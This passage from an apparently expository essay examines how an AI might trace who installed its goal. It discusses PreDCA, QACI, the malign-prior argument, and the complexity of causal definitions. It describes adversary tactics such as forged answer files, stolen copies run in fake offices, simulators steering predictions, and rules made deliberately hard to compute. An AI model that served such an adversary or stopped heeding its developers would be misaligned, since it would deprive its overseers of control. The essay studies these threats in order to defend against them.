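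Kosoy has since renamed PreDCA to Computational Superimitation and its underlying theory to formal computational realism. The proposal still specifies informally what the AI should optimise, and it includes no algorithm for doing so. When she first set out PreDCA, one of her main concerns was that the definition of a precursor might have major conceptual holes, which she thought only further mathematical research could rule out.

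In 2026 a critic worried that very few people understood the proposal's assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that its developers would not decide on their own that it was ready. Kosoy answered for herself and her research group, CORAL. She hopes to build a superintelligence based on Computational Superimitation or a later version of it, but only after much more theoretical work. Researchers would first have to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, connect them with physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models. Even then, she would go ahead only if waiting longer had become infeasible because other projects were about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. CORAL would support a global moratorium that also applied to itself, but without one it does not promise to wait for academic consensus.

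### Outputs the universe has information about

Soto has objected to the first building block, the bridge transform. Suppose two programs examine the same formal system in mathematics. One tries to prove that the system is consistent and stops if it succeeds. The other searches for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. They can't both stop, so the result of one can settle the result of the other.

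Suppose that only the first program is running. An AI that understands the connection will reason that if the second program had produced a different result, the first would have too, and the physical world would have been different. The bridge transform therefore counts the second program as running, even though no machine has ever run it. Soto concludes that the method detects which outputs the universe *has information about*, rather than which programs it runs. He adds that the same problem arises with programs that provably stop, so it doesn't depend on the mathematics of endless searches.

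This matters for tracing an AI's origin because agents are programs in this theory. If some running program settles what an agent would have done, that agent could appear on the list of candidates without ever having existed. The number of copies of a program is also not well defined in the theory. If the developers and the adversary send bit-for-bit identical installers, the theory treats them as one program, so the AI cannot ask which copy started it. It would have to look for a difference between the senders.

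Soto expected that fixing the feature would require a substantial change to the framework, because it follows naturally from how the framework works. Kosoy has acknowledged the feature herself.

The theory also had a separate difficulty, the *monotonicity problem*. In its original form, an AI could never prefer that a program not run, so it could not count the running of a suffering program as bad. Marcus Ogren addressed this in a 2025 post, and Kosoy now thinks the problem has a seemingly satisfactory solution. That solution does not by itself answer Soto's objection, which is about which programs the AI takes to be running rather than what it can value.

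### Pointing to a file instead of a person

Tamsin Leake took several ideas from PreDCA but wanted more assurance that the AI would find its user and not, for example, a nearby fly or the process of evolution. In Leake's proposal, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), the AI locates a piece of data.

Before anyone launches the AI, a person generates a random file, perhaps several gigabytes long, so that it is unlikely to occur anywhere else. The person opens the file and, if it contains a question instead of random data, spends about a week writing an answer in a second file. The first file is actually random, so there is no question to answer. The AI's goal is a mathematical expression that defines what the person would have written if the file had contained a question, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions. The AI then chooses the action with the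 highest expected score.

To define this, Leake treats possible universes as computations and considers pairs of programs, one that extracts the file from a state of the world and one that rebuilds that state with a different file of the same length. Shorter programs get more weight, because a long one could contain the whole file and "find" it in any universe. After the replacement, the computation runs forward until another program locates the answer. The person can also ask for further rounds, each continuing the previous week's work. The expression requires the AI to come after the answer, which is meant to stop the AI from influencing what the person writes.

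Replacing the file is an intervention in the sense used in causal models. QACI therefore doesn't require identifying the actual cause of anything, and an adversary gains nothing by installing the same file first or by waiting to install it.

But an adversary who is ready to act can still do harm. Suppose the adversary monitors the person's computer and will replace the answer if the file contains a question. In the actual world the file is random and the adversary does nothing, but in the imagined world it contains a question, so the adversary writes the answer that the AI will follow. The Halpern–Pearl definition could disregard this adversary by holding the interference at its actual value of 0. QACI instead lets everything happen as it would once the question is in the file, including the action of a backup that never acted in reality.

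Leake distinguishes two ways the AI might locate the wrong data. Accidental matches elsewhere in the universe should mostly be noise, which the correct matches can outweigh. Deliberate forgeries are harder to deal with. A later AI, or an alien superintelligence, could fill its surroundings with files that look like answers. Leake's countermeasures include a long cryptographic signature on each answer, a preference for the answer closest in time after the question, and a large body of identifying data, such as a copy of Wikipedia, to pick out our world.

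Whether these would be enough is an open problem. Leake asks whether, if every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, a hostile superintelligence could produce any file the developers might choose. Another unsolved case is one where someone launches a hostile AI during the imagined week, before the person answering has finished.

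## Simulated histories: when the causal model itself is in doubt

In a simulation, an AI can't rely on its records of who installed it, because they all come from the simulator. Two situations are easy to confuse. In the first, the AI runs on the developers' server in the ordinary world but thinks it might be in a simulation. No simulator has acted on it, and simulators can influence it only through its beliefs. In the second, the AI runs inside a simulation, and whoever built the simulation is one of the causes of its running.

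The AI has the same program and the same observations in both situations, so it will act the same way in both. The developers might therefore want it to act as if it were in the ordinary world, since its actions affect them only there. But simulators can be in the ordinary world too. An adversary could steal a copy of the AI, run it in a fake office and collect the work it thinks it is doing for the developers.

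### Why simple explanations may contain simulators

An AI that learns from experience needs a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible explanations before it sees any evidence. A well-known ideal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, treats explanations as computer programs and favours short ones. The probability of a string of data x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum covers every program p that prints x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, and no computer can calculate it exactly, but researchers often use it as a model of ideal learning.

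In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that simulators could gain control of this prior. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument by asking for the shortest program that predicts what a person will type. A program that simulates only the Earth must describe the Earth's starting state, which would take about 10⁵¹ bits for the electrons alone. A shorter program specifies the laws and starting conditions of the whole universe, runs the simulation, and then locates the person in it. This takes an enormous amount of unnecessary computation, but the prior depends only on the program's length.

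Specifying where to find the person still takes many bits. A program could instead run a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve, simulate our universe and write their predictions somewhere easy to find. If this program is shorter, those beings control part of the prediction. They could predict accurately for years and then give a false answer when an important decision depended on it. This plan wouldn't make the program longer, because the beings would think of it themselves.

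Xu makes a rough estimate using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The rules, a starting pattern and a place to read the output might take about 16 bytes, and he considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for a universe that produces intelligent life. He thinks it takes at least a million bytes to pick out somebody's important decision with this prior. Including intelligent beings in an explanation therefore adds little to its length.

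Kosoy thinks the danger does not depend on Solomonoff's prior, and illustrates this with a story in the discussion of Xu's essay. A very intelligent being wakes without memories, surrounded by wizards who have summoned it to save their world. It soon discovers the world's simple laws, but they don't explain why it is the "Holy One" rather than a milkmaid. Simulators would explain this, because they would have good reason to simulate the Holy One's point of view and little reason to simulate the milkmaid's. The Holy One concludes that simulators are its real summoners and sets out to please them. An AI about to make important decisions is in a similar position.

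Kosoy says this reasoning needs three things: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out what simulators elsewhere would want, and hypotheses about the AI's own observations rather than about the universe as a whole. Hypotheses about the AI's observations need a *bridge rule*, which maps the state of the universe to what the AI sees. In the ordinary world the bridge rule is long. Simulators can shorten it by putting the AI's observations somewhere easy to describe.

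Simulators could influence an AI without changing its view of who installed it. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest oracle that has to predict whether humanity's president will be happier after fighting some aliens or after giving in to their demands. Normal calculations favor fighting, but the oracle also considers that it may be in a simulation. If most of the simulations it considers likely would show the president regretting a war, it will predict that giving in leads to a happier president, which amounts to advising surrender. A test of actual causation can help an AI decide whom to serve, but it can't protect the AI's predictions from this kind of influence.

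### Doubts about the argument

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he at first rejected the argument. He reasoned that if an ideal learner thinks it is probably in a simulation, perhaps we should think so too, and nobody is attacking anything. He changed his mind because Solomonoff's prior ignores the fact that a learner must run on a physical computer. The learner is therefore surprised to find itself inside a machine, which can lead it to accept strange explanations.

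Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, another writer on these questions, of what each program must contain:

- **Ordinary world:** the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the AI's location.
- **Simulation:** the laws of physics, different starting conditions and the simulation's location.

If the laws are the same, the two programs could have about the same length. An advanced civilisation might run a trillion simulations, but picking out one of them normally takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of their number. The result then depends on whether the simulations are easier to locate than the AI in the ordinary world, which nobody knows.

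Wyeth also says that the simulators' universe would have to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early. That life would have to care a great deal about influencing other universes and have vast computing power to spare. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, though he finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that simulators could know enough. They live in a computable universe and the prior is uncomputable, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute would penalise slow programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe first is very slow. One reader answered that an expert on a government panel can learn to sway the government without building a copy of it. This seems right,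 but it is harder to sway a stranger in another universe than a government one has met.

Simulators would also have to know which part of their universe the program reads out as its prediction, and they could not learn this by observation. Even if they guessed correctly, a false prediction would reduce their program's weight and might lead the user to stop running it. Most of the population might prefer not to take that risk.

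John Wentworth raises a more formal objection in a review of Xu's essay. Given enough data, Solomonoff's method provably predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so simulators who keep giving false answers lose their influence. Wentworth notes that this guarantee fails when the world reacts to the predictions, as it does whenever people act on them. Christiano replies that simulators could save their false answers for important decisions where no feedback arrives in time. The question "who installed you?" seems to be such a case, because an AI that answers it wrongly may never be corrected, particularly if it has stopped listening to the developers.

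These doubts make it less likely that simulators dominate an AI's beliefs, but they don't quantify the risk. An AI could still assign simulators a probability of a few percent, which may be enough to cause trouble.

### Two models, each with a correct verdict

Suppose the AI is left with two hypotheses. In the first, ordinary one, the developers installed it at noon, so G = H and H = 1. In the second, a simulator runs a computer in which all this appears to happen. Let M be 1 if the simulator runs the simulation. If the simulator forged the records and there are no developers in the simulation, then G = M.

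The but-for test and the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition both return the developers in the first model and the simulator in the second. Each answer is correct for its model, because each model has only one possible installer. A better definition of "cause" would return the same two answers and would not help the AI choose between the models.

To choose, the AI needs evidence, and Bayes's rule says how much the evidence should count:

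new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence in the ordinary world ÷ probability of the evidence in the simulation)

Suppose the AI starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world. It then reads a log that shows the developers installing it at noon. A competent simulator would have produced exactly this log, so both hypotheses give it the same probability and the odds stay at 9 to 1. A thousand more logs wouldn't change them if the simulator forged those equally well. Under Solomonoff's prior, these odds mean the simulation program is only about 3.2 bits longer than the ordinary one.

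The odds change only if the hypotheses predict different things. If the AI expects a simulator to intervene visibly in half of all important decisions, each important decision that passes without an intervention doubles the odds against the simulation. After ten such decisions, the odds against it are 9,216 to 1. Wei Dai points out that simulators could avoid this by abandoning old simulations and starting new ones from the latest undisturbed moment. The AI would then always be about as likely to be in a new simulation as it was at the start.

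### How small odds can decide what the AI does

At odds of 9 to 1, an AI that acted only on the more probable hypothesis would serve the developers. Some proposals instead combine the goals from all the hypotheses, so the method of combining them matters as much as the odds.

Suppose the AI must choose between an action the developers want and one the simulator wants. It scores each party's preferred action 1 on that party's scale and the other action 0. If it weights the scores by probability and adds them up, the developers' action gets 0.9 and the simulator's gets 0.1.

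Now suppose the simulator's scores are 100 times larger, perhaps because its universe is much bigger and contains more of what the simulator wants. The simulator's action gets 0.1 × 100 = 10, while the developers' action still gets 0.9. The AI serves the simulator even though it thinks there is a 90 percent chance the simulator doesn't exist. Any factor above 9 would lead the AI to the same choice.

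The factor of 100 is also hard to justify or rule out. Multiplying all of a party's scores by 100 doesn't change what it would choose, so we can't tell from its behaviour which scale is right for comparing its scores with another party's.

One remedy is to normalise the goals, for example by rescaling each party's scores so that its worst possible outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1. The simulator's larger universe then gives it no advantage, but the simulator can still win when the developers care little about a choice. For example, the developers might give their preferred action 1 and the simulator's action 0.95, while the simulator gives the two actions 0 and 1. With weights of 0.9 for the developers and 0.1 for the simulator, the developers' action totals 0.9 and the simulator's totals 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955.

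Kosoy suggests another remedy, a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its probability. If the ordinary hypothesis has probability 0.9 and the simulation hypothesis has 0.1, the ordinary hypothesis wins every choice between two actions, however strong the simulator's preference. This protection ends when the simulators have more than half the weight and agree on what they want.

| Method | Developers' action | Simulator's action | AI serves |
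|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal scales | 0.9 | 0.1 | developers |
| Weighted sum, simulator's scale 100 times larger | 0.9 | 10 | simulator |
| Normalised sum, developers care strongly | 0.9 | 0.1 | developers |
| Normalised sum, developers nearly indifferent | 0.9 | 0.955 | simulator |
| Vote at odds of 9 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | developers |
| Vote if simulators have 60 percent | 0.4 | 0.6 | simulator |

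For an AI that should serve its developers, voting looks safest when simulators are improbable. If Christiano's argument is right and simulators have most of the weight, neither normalising nor voting helps.

The AI could instead ignore simulators and always act as if it were in the ordinary world. Simulators elsewhere would then gain nothing by simulating it. But to follow this policy, the AI must recognise which of its hypotheses involve simulators. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's essay objected that, from the AI's perspective, such hypotheses are just its beliefs about how the world works, not an attack, and that it needs some beliefs to choose its actions. If the AI's world model is a neural network that only outputs predictions, there may be no label showing which hypotheses involve simulators.

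### The author of a goal inside a simulation

Now suppose that the AI really is in a simulation, and that the simulator did not just forge some records. The simulation contains detailed copies of the developers, who discuss the project, write the instruction and install it. H now stands for what these simulated developers do:

H = M  
G = H

Without the simulator there would be no simulated developers, and without their installation the AI would not run, so the simulator and the developers are both but-for causes. Both are also causes under Lewis's causal chains, all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the NESS test, the definitions by Beckers and Vennekens, and productive actual causation. Accounts that differ on idle backups and railway switches give the same result here because the only causal route to the outcome runs from the simulator through the developers.

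To find an author, we can ask why the AI has this instruction rather than "make paperclips". The answer depends on what the simulator controlled.

| What the simulator did | Causes of the AI's running at all | Causes of its having this instruction rather than another |
|---|---|---|
| started a simulated world without choosing how it would develop | simulator and simulated developers | simulated developers |
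| chose a history in which the developers write this instruction | simulator and simulated developers | simulator and simulated developers |
| forged the records, with no developers in the simulation | simulator | simulator |

In the first case, the simulator could only run the world or not. Without the simulation the AI would not exist, but neither choice would have given it a different instruction. The simulated developers could have written something else, so only they pass the but-for test. In the second case, the simulator could have chosen a history with another instruction, so the simulator and the developers both pass. In the third, the people mentioned in the forged log do not exist, and the log itself is not a cause, because changing it while leaving everything else alone would not change the instruction.

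Lewis's theory of influence does give a ranking, but it favours the simulator in the second case, because someone who can adjust every detail of a world can alter the AI in many more ways than the people in that world can. Production gives different answers at different levels. Within the simulated world, an unbroken chain of events leads from the developers' keyboards to the AI. In the simulator's world, the same events are steps in a computer's operation, and each state of that computer produces the next. Hall had already concluded that what counts as a producer depends on the level of description, and in a simulation the choice of level determines whom the AI serves.

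Lee and Bareinboim borrow a legal doctrine under which another person's voluntary act breaks the chain of causation. This doctrine would select the simulated developers, but somebody would first have to decide whether simulated people can act voluntarily when the simulator has chosen their history.

The three cases differ in whether there are people behind the logs, but the logs look the same in each, so the AI can't tell which row of the table applies.

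### Whether a simulated installation is real

In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers holds that if we are in a simulation, the objects around us are real but made of digital processes. On his view, physical theories describe structure, so photons are whatever plays the role of photons. Similarly, a server or a file would be whatever plays the role of a server or a file. If so, simulated developers have real servers and files, and "the developers installed me" is true in the simulation when people there went through the steps of an installation.

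Terry Horgan, whom Chalmers is answering, thinks a brain in a vat has largely false beliefs about its surroundings. He holds that we are directly acquainted with spatial properties, and that nothing in a simulation has those properties. On this view, the AI would be wrong to believe that somebody installed it on a server in an office. Chalmers grants that one layer of our experience would be false in a simulation, but compares this with colour. Science has shown that apples don't have the simple, primitive redness they appear to have, but we still correctly call them red.

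Chalmers's view is more useful for an AI that should serve its developers. If "installer" means whoever plays the installer's role in the AI's surroundings, the word refers to the developers in the ordinary world and to their copies in a detailed simulation. Accurate copies would want much the same things as the originals, so the AI would pursue much the same goals under either hypothesis, and it would matter much less which one is more likely.

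This doesn't remove the simulator from the causal history. Chalmers treats the simulation hypothesis as a kind of creation hypothesis, so the AI would have both installers and a creator. If its instruction were "serve whoever made you", his view would not determine which of them to serve. His view also gives no protection if the simulator controls what the copies want or what happens to them after the AI acts.

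Christopher Peacocke, another critic of Chalmers, thinks that people can know they aren't in a simulation. He argues that when someone sees a cube, their evidence is that there is a cube. Someone in a simulation lacks this evidence because, in his view, simulations contain no real cubes. An AI could likewise reason that it is reading a real log and so must be in the ordinary world. But a simulated AI would reason the same way and be wrong. Chalmers mentions the reply that whether one has this evidence is part of what one is trying to find out. This reply seems decisive for the AI, since it cannot find out which situation it is in by using a rule that it would follow equally confidently in both.

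### Kosoy's defences

Kosoy's first defence is the step in PreDCA that discards any hypothesis in which one of the AI's precursors looks malign. A simulator counts as a precursor because it could have switched off the simulation, so a hypothesis with a malign-looking simulator is discarded. This removes the hypothesis's score of 10 from the weighted sum and leaves the developers with the highest score, 0.9.

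The classifier that recognises malign precursors may have to be very good, though not perfect. If simulators have a total score of 10, the classifier must remove more than 91 percent of that score to bring it below 0.9. It would also miss the adversary with the stolen copy and the fake office, because PreDCA classifies humans as benign.

Kosoy's underlying theory also gives simulators less weight from the start. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, so they don't need bridge rules, and simulators can't gain an advantage from a shorter one. She says this removes their "astronomical" advantage but doesn't eliminate them entirely. The AI could then use a confidence threshold, for example by pausing whenever a hypothesis with at least 1 percent probability implies that the AI's plan is bad.

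Christiano doubts that the theory achieves enough. Methods of this kind stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 percent of the probability. For the methods to work, the true hypothesis can be at most about 30 bits longer than the malign ones, and he does not think that removing bridge rules guarantees this. Kosoy replies that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and she asks what a simulation would explain about those that the ordinary hypothesis doesn't. She allows that if simulators turned out to like universes with precisely our physical constants, it would be reasonable to take them seriously.

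Kosoy's second defence relies on the tight causal loop by which the AI identifies its user. The AI's observations would soon refute a simulation that differed noticeably from the ordinary world. To avoid this, the simulator has to compute the user's response to everything the AI does, and the AI's response to the user. The simulation then contains the same tight loop, so the AI's test selects the simulated user rather than the simulator. But Kosoy says a clever simulator might still arrange for a malign agent to pass as the user, so she doesn't think this defence replaces the search for malign precursors.

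For the third defence, Kosoy conjectures that two agents should converge on similar beliefs if they follow her theory, live in the same universe, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. She calls this the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. If it is true, the AI would take a simulation seriously only if its user, reasoning in the same way, would too.

Kosoy argues for it by imagining two people, Alice, who is very influential, and Bob, who is not. If each tries only to explain their own observations, Alice has more reason than Bob to believe in simulators, because simulators would be more interested in her. But if Alice can see Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her life must also include him. Under Kosoy's theory, Bob must then consider that he might be the Bob in Alice's simulation, and he should give that simulation about the same probability as she does. The same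 should hold for an AI and the user sitting in front of it.

An early version of the conjecture required the two agents to share a universe, be in close causal contact, have no special place in that universe and start from compatible priors. It possibly also required them to have similar goals. This last condition could make the argument circular, because the AI would need a goal similar to the user's to form similar beliefs, but it can learn the user's goal only by having the right beliefs. Kosoy mentions that there might be a way around this but doesn't have one.

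Human users are a further difficulty, because Kosoy says it is unclear whether they reason as her theory requires. In the discussion of the Holy One, a sceptical reader said that no abstract argument about simulators would make him stab his family. Kosoy replied that people let surgeons cut them open for their own good, and that somebody convinced that stabbing would send the family to heaven might see it the same way. Her reply is fair as a point about belief, but it suggests that agreement between an AI and its user is not very reassuring alone, since they could agree because they share the same mistaken belief in simulators.

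### Thresholds and rough copies of the user

Kosoy's version of user detection counts an agent as a user if its loop with the AI is tighter than some threshold. Soto challenged this criterion, suggesting that a simulator might change the simulated world so that its own loop met the threshold and the user's didn't.

Kosoy replied that the simulator can't loosen the user's loop, because the AI would notice the difference. Soto answered that this holds only if the AI knows every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could make tiny changes in places the AI hasn't examined, such as parts of the user's brain, so that information takes longer to travel between them. Kosoy pointed out that a small delay would still leave the user inside the threshold, and Soto accepted this. Kosoy's answer is good if the threshold leaves some margin, but it doesn't show that the simulator can't get inside too.

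She then raised a problem she considered more serious. A simulator might include only a rough copy of the user, good enough to fool the AI but too crude to count as an agent. The AI's test would then fail to identify the user and might pick out another agent instead. This would also weaken the agreement argument, since the real user would have no reason to expect to be such a crude copy.

Kosoy suggested two possible answers. One is to widen the AI's definition of an agent to include rough copies, which would need care because a looser definition could also admit things that are not people. The other is that any copy good enough to fool the AI might have to be an agent with similar goals. That would be a strong result, but it is a guess, and nobody has worked out the mathematics. It is also less plausible when the AI sees little of the user, because someone who only types short messages is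 much easier to imitate than someone the AI watches through a camera all day.

Soto worried more broadly that simulators have too many possible tricks for any procedure to exclude them all. Kosoy compared the problem with cryptography, where a protocol can be secure against every attack of a certain kind even though nobody can list the attacks. Such security usually rests on unproved assumptions about which calculations are hard and on a precise model of the attacker, and no such model exists yet for simulators.

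Solomonoff's guarantee about prediction is a theorem, but it doesn't cover a world that reacts to the predictions. The claim that simulators dominate the prior rests on informal estimates of program lengths. The agreement conjecture has no proof. When Kosoy first mentioned it in the discussion of Xu's essay, she said she did not have "even a theorem statement", though she has since stated it informally. Her replies to Soto are also informal, and she hopes to turn them into a theorem or at least a well-supported conjecture.

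## What must be known and computed to trace a goal

Even if an AI isn't in a simulation and its designers have chosen the right variables, it can't tell who installed it from the variables alone. It also needs the equations that connect them and the values they actually took. In the race between two installers, an AI that knows both parties sent one, but not whose arrived first, is missing values. If it knows the order of arrival but not whether the server locks after the first installer, it is missing an equation. Either kind of missing information can change which party counts as the cause. Once the AI has both the equations and the values, it can compute the cause, though this can take a very long time.

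### Why many cases may not settle one

The obvious way to learn the equations is to experiment on many servers. Suppose the developers have a thousand similar servers and choose at random which ones get their installer. The AI ends up running on half of the servers that got it and on half of those that didn't. At least two explanations fit:

- The installer does nothing, and something else starts the AI on half of the servers.
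- On half of the servers, the AI runs only with the installer. On the other half, it runs only without it.

If a server got the installer and is running the AI, the first explanation implies that the AI would have run there without the installer, and the second implies that it would not. We can't find out which is right by repeating the experiment, because nobody can both send and not send the installer to the same server at the same moment.

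Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much such data can establish. They study the *probability of necessity*, or PN, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the candidate cause, given that both in fact occurred. For the developers' installer, with G₀ standing for the value G would have had if H had been 0,

PN = P(G₀ = 0 | H = 1, G = 1)

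Let p be the share of servers that run the AI with the installer, and q the share that run it without. If the developers chose the servers at random, then

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

With p and q both at one half, PN can be anything from 0 to 1. Other values of p and q can narrow that range. Suppose the AI runs on 90 percent of servers with the installer and on 30 percent without it. Out of every 100 servers, 90 would run the AI with the installer. At most 30 of those would have run it anyway, so at least 60 of the 90, or 67 percent, needed the installer. Without the installer, 70 of the 100 servers would not run the AI, so at most 70 of the 90, or 78 percent, needed it. If we also know that the installer never stops an AI that would otherwise have run, PN equals the lower figure.

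Randomised experiments can also mislead when the people in the actual case made their own choices. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who weren't. From these figures alone, PN would seem to be only 12.5 percent. But among patients who decided for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died. Among 1,000 such users and 1,000 such non-users, the experiment's rate of 14 per 1,000 implies that 28 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The non-users who died account for all 28, so both of the users who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is 100 percent.

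Knowing some of the causal structure can narrow the range further. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does this by ruling out explanations that conflict with the known part of the causal diagram.

PN is a but-for measure, so it can be low for the actual cause when a backup would have produced the same result. Suppose the developers' installer always works, and an adversary's program would start the AI on 95 percent of servers if the developers sent nothing. Then p is 1, q is 0.95 and both bounds equal 5 percent. The data determine PN exactly, but it is useless for identifying who installed the AI, because the developers installed it on every server they sent it to. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN is too crude for processes with several stages, and that the definition must account for the intermediate steps.

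*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same weakness. A bank rejects all women and checks only men's credit. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. PN and related measures assign about as much responsibility to her bad credit as to her gender, although the bank never looked at her credit. The 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition holds fixed the fact that she didn't fail a credit check and correctly identifies her gender as the cause.

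PN works better for the contrastive question of why the AI has this instruction rather than another. The developers could send a different instruction to some of the servers. If the AI always runs with whatever they sent, PN for the instruction is 100 percent, even if every server has a backup.

### How hard the search is

Even with a complete and correct model, the AI has to search for a witness to test one candidate under the 2015 definition. The race between two installers has three other variables that could be held at their actual values, which gives eight sets to try. A model with 60 such variables has about 10¹⁸ sets, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 36 years.

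Cleverer methods can often avoid most of this work, but probably not always. Computer scientists sort problems by how their difficulty grows with size. A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer has a certificate that is quick to check. Here the certificate is a witness and an alternative value for the candidate, which can be checked by solving the equations once to see whether the outcome disappears. A problem is in co-NP if a "no" answer has such a certificate. The hardest problems in a class are called *complete* for it, and no known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

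Halpern proved that testing whether a single variable's value is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. His proof turns a well-known hard problem, deciding whether any values make a logical formula φ true, into a question about causes. The model has a variable X₀ whose actual value is 0, variables X₁ to Xₙ that copy it, and an outcome Y = X₀ ∧ φ, where φ is a formula over the copies. To test whether X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1. Every copy then becomes 1, except those we hold at their actual value of 0. The held copies are the witness, so choosing a witness means choosing which variables in φ are false. X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some choice makes φ true, so a fast test for causes would also be a fast way to decide whether φ can be made true.

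For causes made up of several variables, the AI must also check that no smaller subset of them would qualify as a cause, which is a co-NP problem. The combined problem belongs to a class called Dᴾ, in which the answer is yes exactly when the answers to an NP question and a co-NP question are both yes.

The older definitions are generally harder to compute, because they also require that the effect still occur when we return various other variables to their actual values. Checking a proposed witness can therefore require another search. The class Σ₂ᴾ covers problems of this form, in which some choice must work against every possible reply, such as finding a chess move that wins whatever the opponent does next. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) determined how hard the 2005 version is and introduced a new class for it,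 D₂ᴾ, which combines a Σ₂ᴾ question with one of the opposite kind. The table shows the class for which each problem is complete.

| Version | One variable, on/off models | One variable, any model | Several variables, any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP | Σ₂ᴾ | not needed, since every cause is a single variable |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | D₂ᴾ |
| 2015 | NP | NP | Dᴾ |

These results describe the worst cases, and many real systems are much easier. *Actual causality in fault trees* shows that applying the 2015 definition to fault trees takes polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The 2001 and 2005 versions remain NP-complete even there. But ordinary fault trees combine failures using only "and" and "or", and the race between two installers needs a "not" because one installer locks out the other.

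An adversary who writes part of the installation software could also deliberately make the cause hard to compute by making the software's approval rule a formula like φ with hundreds of variables. Deciding who caused the AI to run might then require solving the formula. The developers can guard against this by refusing to run installation code whose rules are too complicated to analyse.

### What current algorithms manage

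Lee and Bareinboim provide an algorithm for their definition, productive actual causation. To save time, it searches for witnesses only among variables that can affect the path from the candidate cause to the outcome. If the number of direct causes per variable and the length of causal paths are both capped, the running time grows only with the square of the number of variables. They tested it on random models with up to 20 on/off variables. When each variable had at most three direct causes, the median time at 20 variables was under a second. Their checkers for three rival definitions exceeded the ten-second limit beyond about 12 variables. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, because its checker also had to look for causes made up of several variables.

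An AI looking for whoever installed its goal needs to find every cause, since an algorithm that stops at the first could find the developers and miss an adversary who is also a cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that provably finds all the causes under the 2015 definition. The method supposes that the outcome did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values would have allowed that. In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3ⁿ for n variables upstream of the outcome, because each can be changed, held fixed or left alone. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, the method solved all 390 test models, which had up to 15 variables, but it ran out of memory at 16. Each further on/off variable doubles the number of combinations to store, so doubling the memory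 would allow only about one more variable.

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, handle much larger models by using the causal diagram to split up the search. They first look for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then among the direct causes of those, and so on. In one test model, which is close to the installation example, several attackers try to obtain a computer's master key, and an attacker can steal or decrypt it only if no earlier attacker has done so in the same way. With ten attackers, the model has more than a hundred variables, and the method found every cause in about 1.2 seconds on average, using roughly 60,000 simulated interventions. Reyd and colleagues also prove that the exact form of their method finds all causes, although Woydt and colleagues call their own guarantee of this the first of its kind.

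Reyd and colleagues also tested what happens when the diagram is wrong, using 300 small random models. With a correct diagram, the exact method found the right set of causes in every model. When they removed up to one true connection per variable, it did so in only 40 percent of models, and with up to two removed, in 14 percent. Adding false connections caused no errors, but it increased the number of simulations per model by a median of 77 percent with one false connection per variable and 138 percent with two. An AI that is unsure whether two parts of a server are connected should therefore include the connection. For the same reason, an adversary gains more by hiding a real connection than by inventing a false one.

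Urbaniak and colleagues avoid the full search for a witness by sampling. They draw witnesses and alternative values at random and measure how often, and by how much, the outcome changes, which gives a graded score. In a test model with four kinds of causal structure, including preemption and overdetermination, the scores agreed with the results of actual causation on all ten checks. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a candidate's score is above zero exactly when it is an actual cause. They concede that sampling doesn't improve the worst case, because it can miss a rare witness.

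A detailed log could make the witness rare in the installation example. Suppose the log records 20 steps between the developers' sending their installer and its arrival. To identify the developers as a cause, we must hold the adversary's failed arrival fixed but none of the 20 steps, since holding any of them fixed would make the installer arrive even if the developers hadn't sent it. If we include each variable with probability one half, only about one set in two million works. Trying small sets first solves the problem here, because holding the adversary's failed arrival fixed is enough. Urbaniak and colleagues found that using small sets reduced accuracy only slightly in their benchmark. But an adversary who knew the AI tried only small sets could arrange for every witness to be large, for instance by preparing many independent backups that must all be held idle.

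### Goals that come from training

So far we have treated the goal as a sentence that somebody installs at a particular moment. But a trained model's dispositions come from very many examples, and there may be no single event to trace them to. We can still ask which examples caused a behaviour by giving each example a variable that is 1 if it was in the training data and 0 if not.

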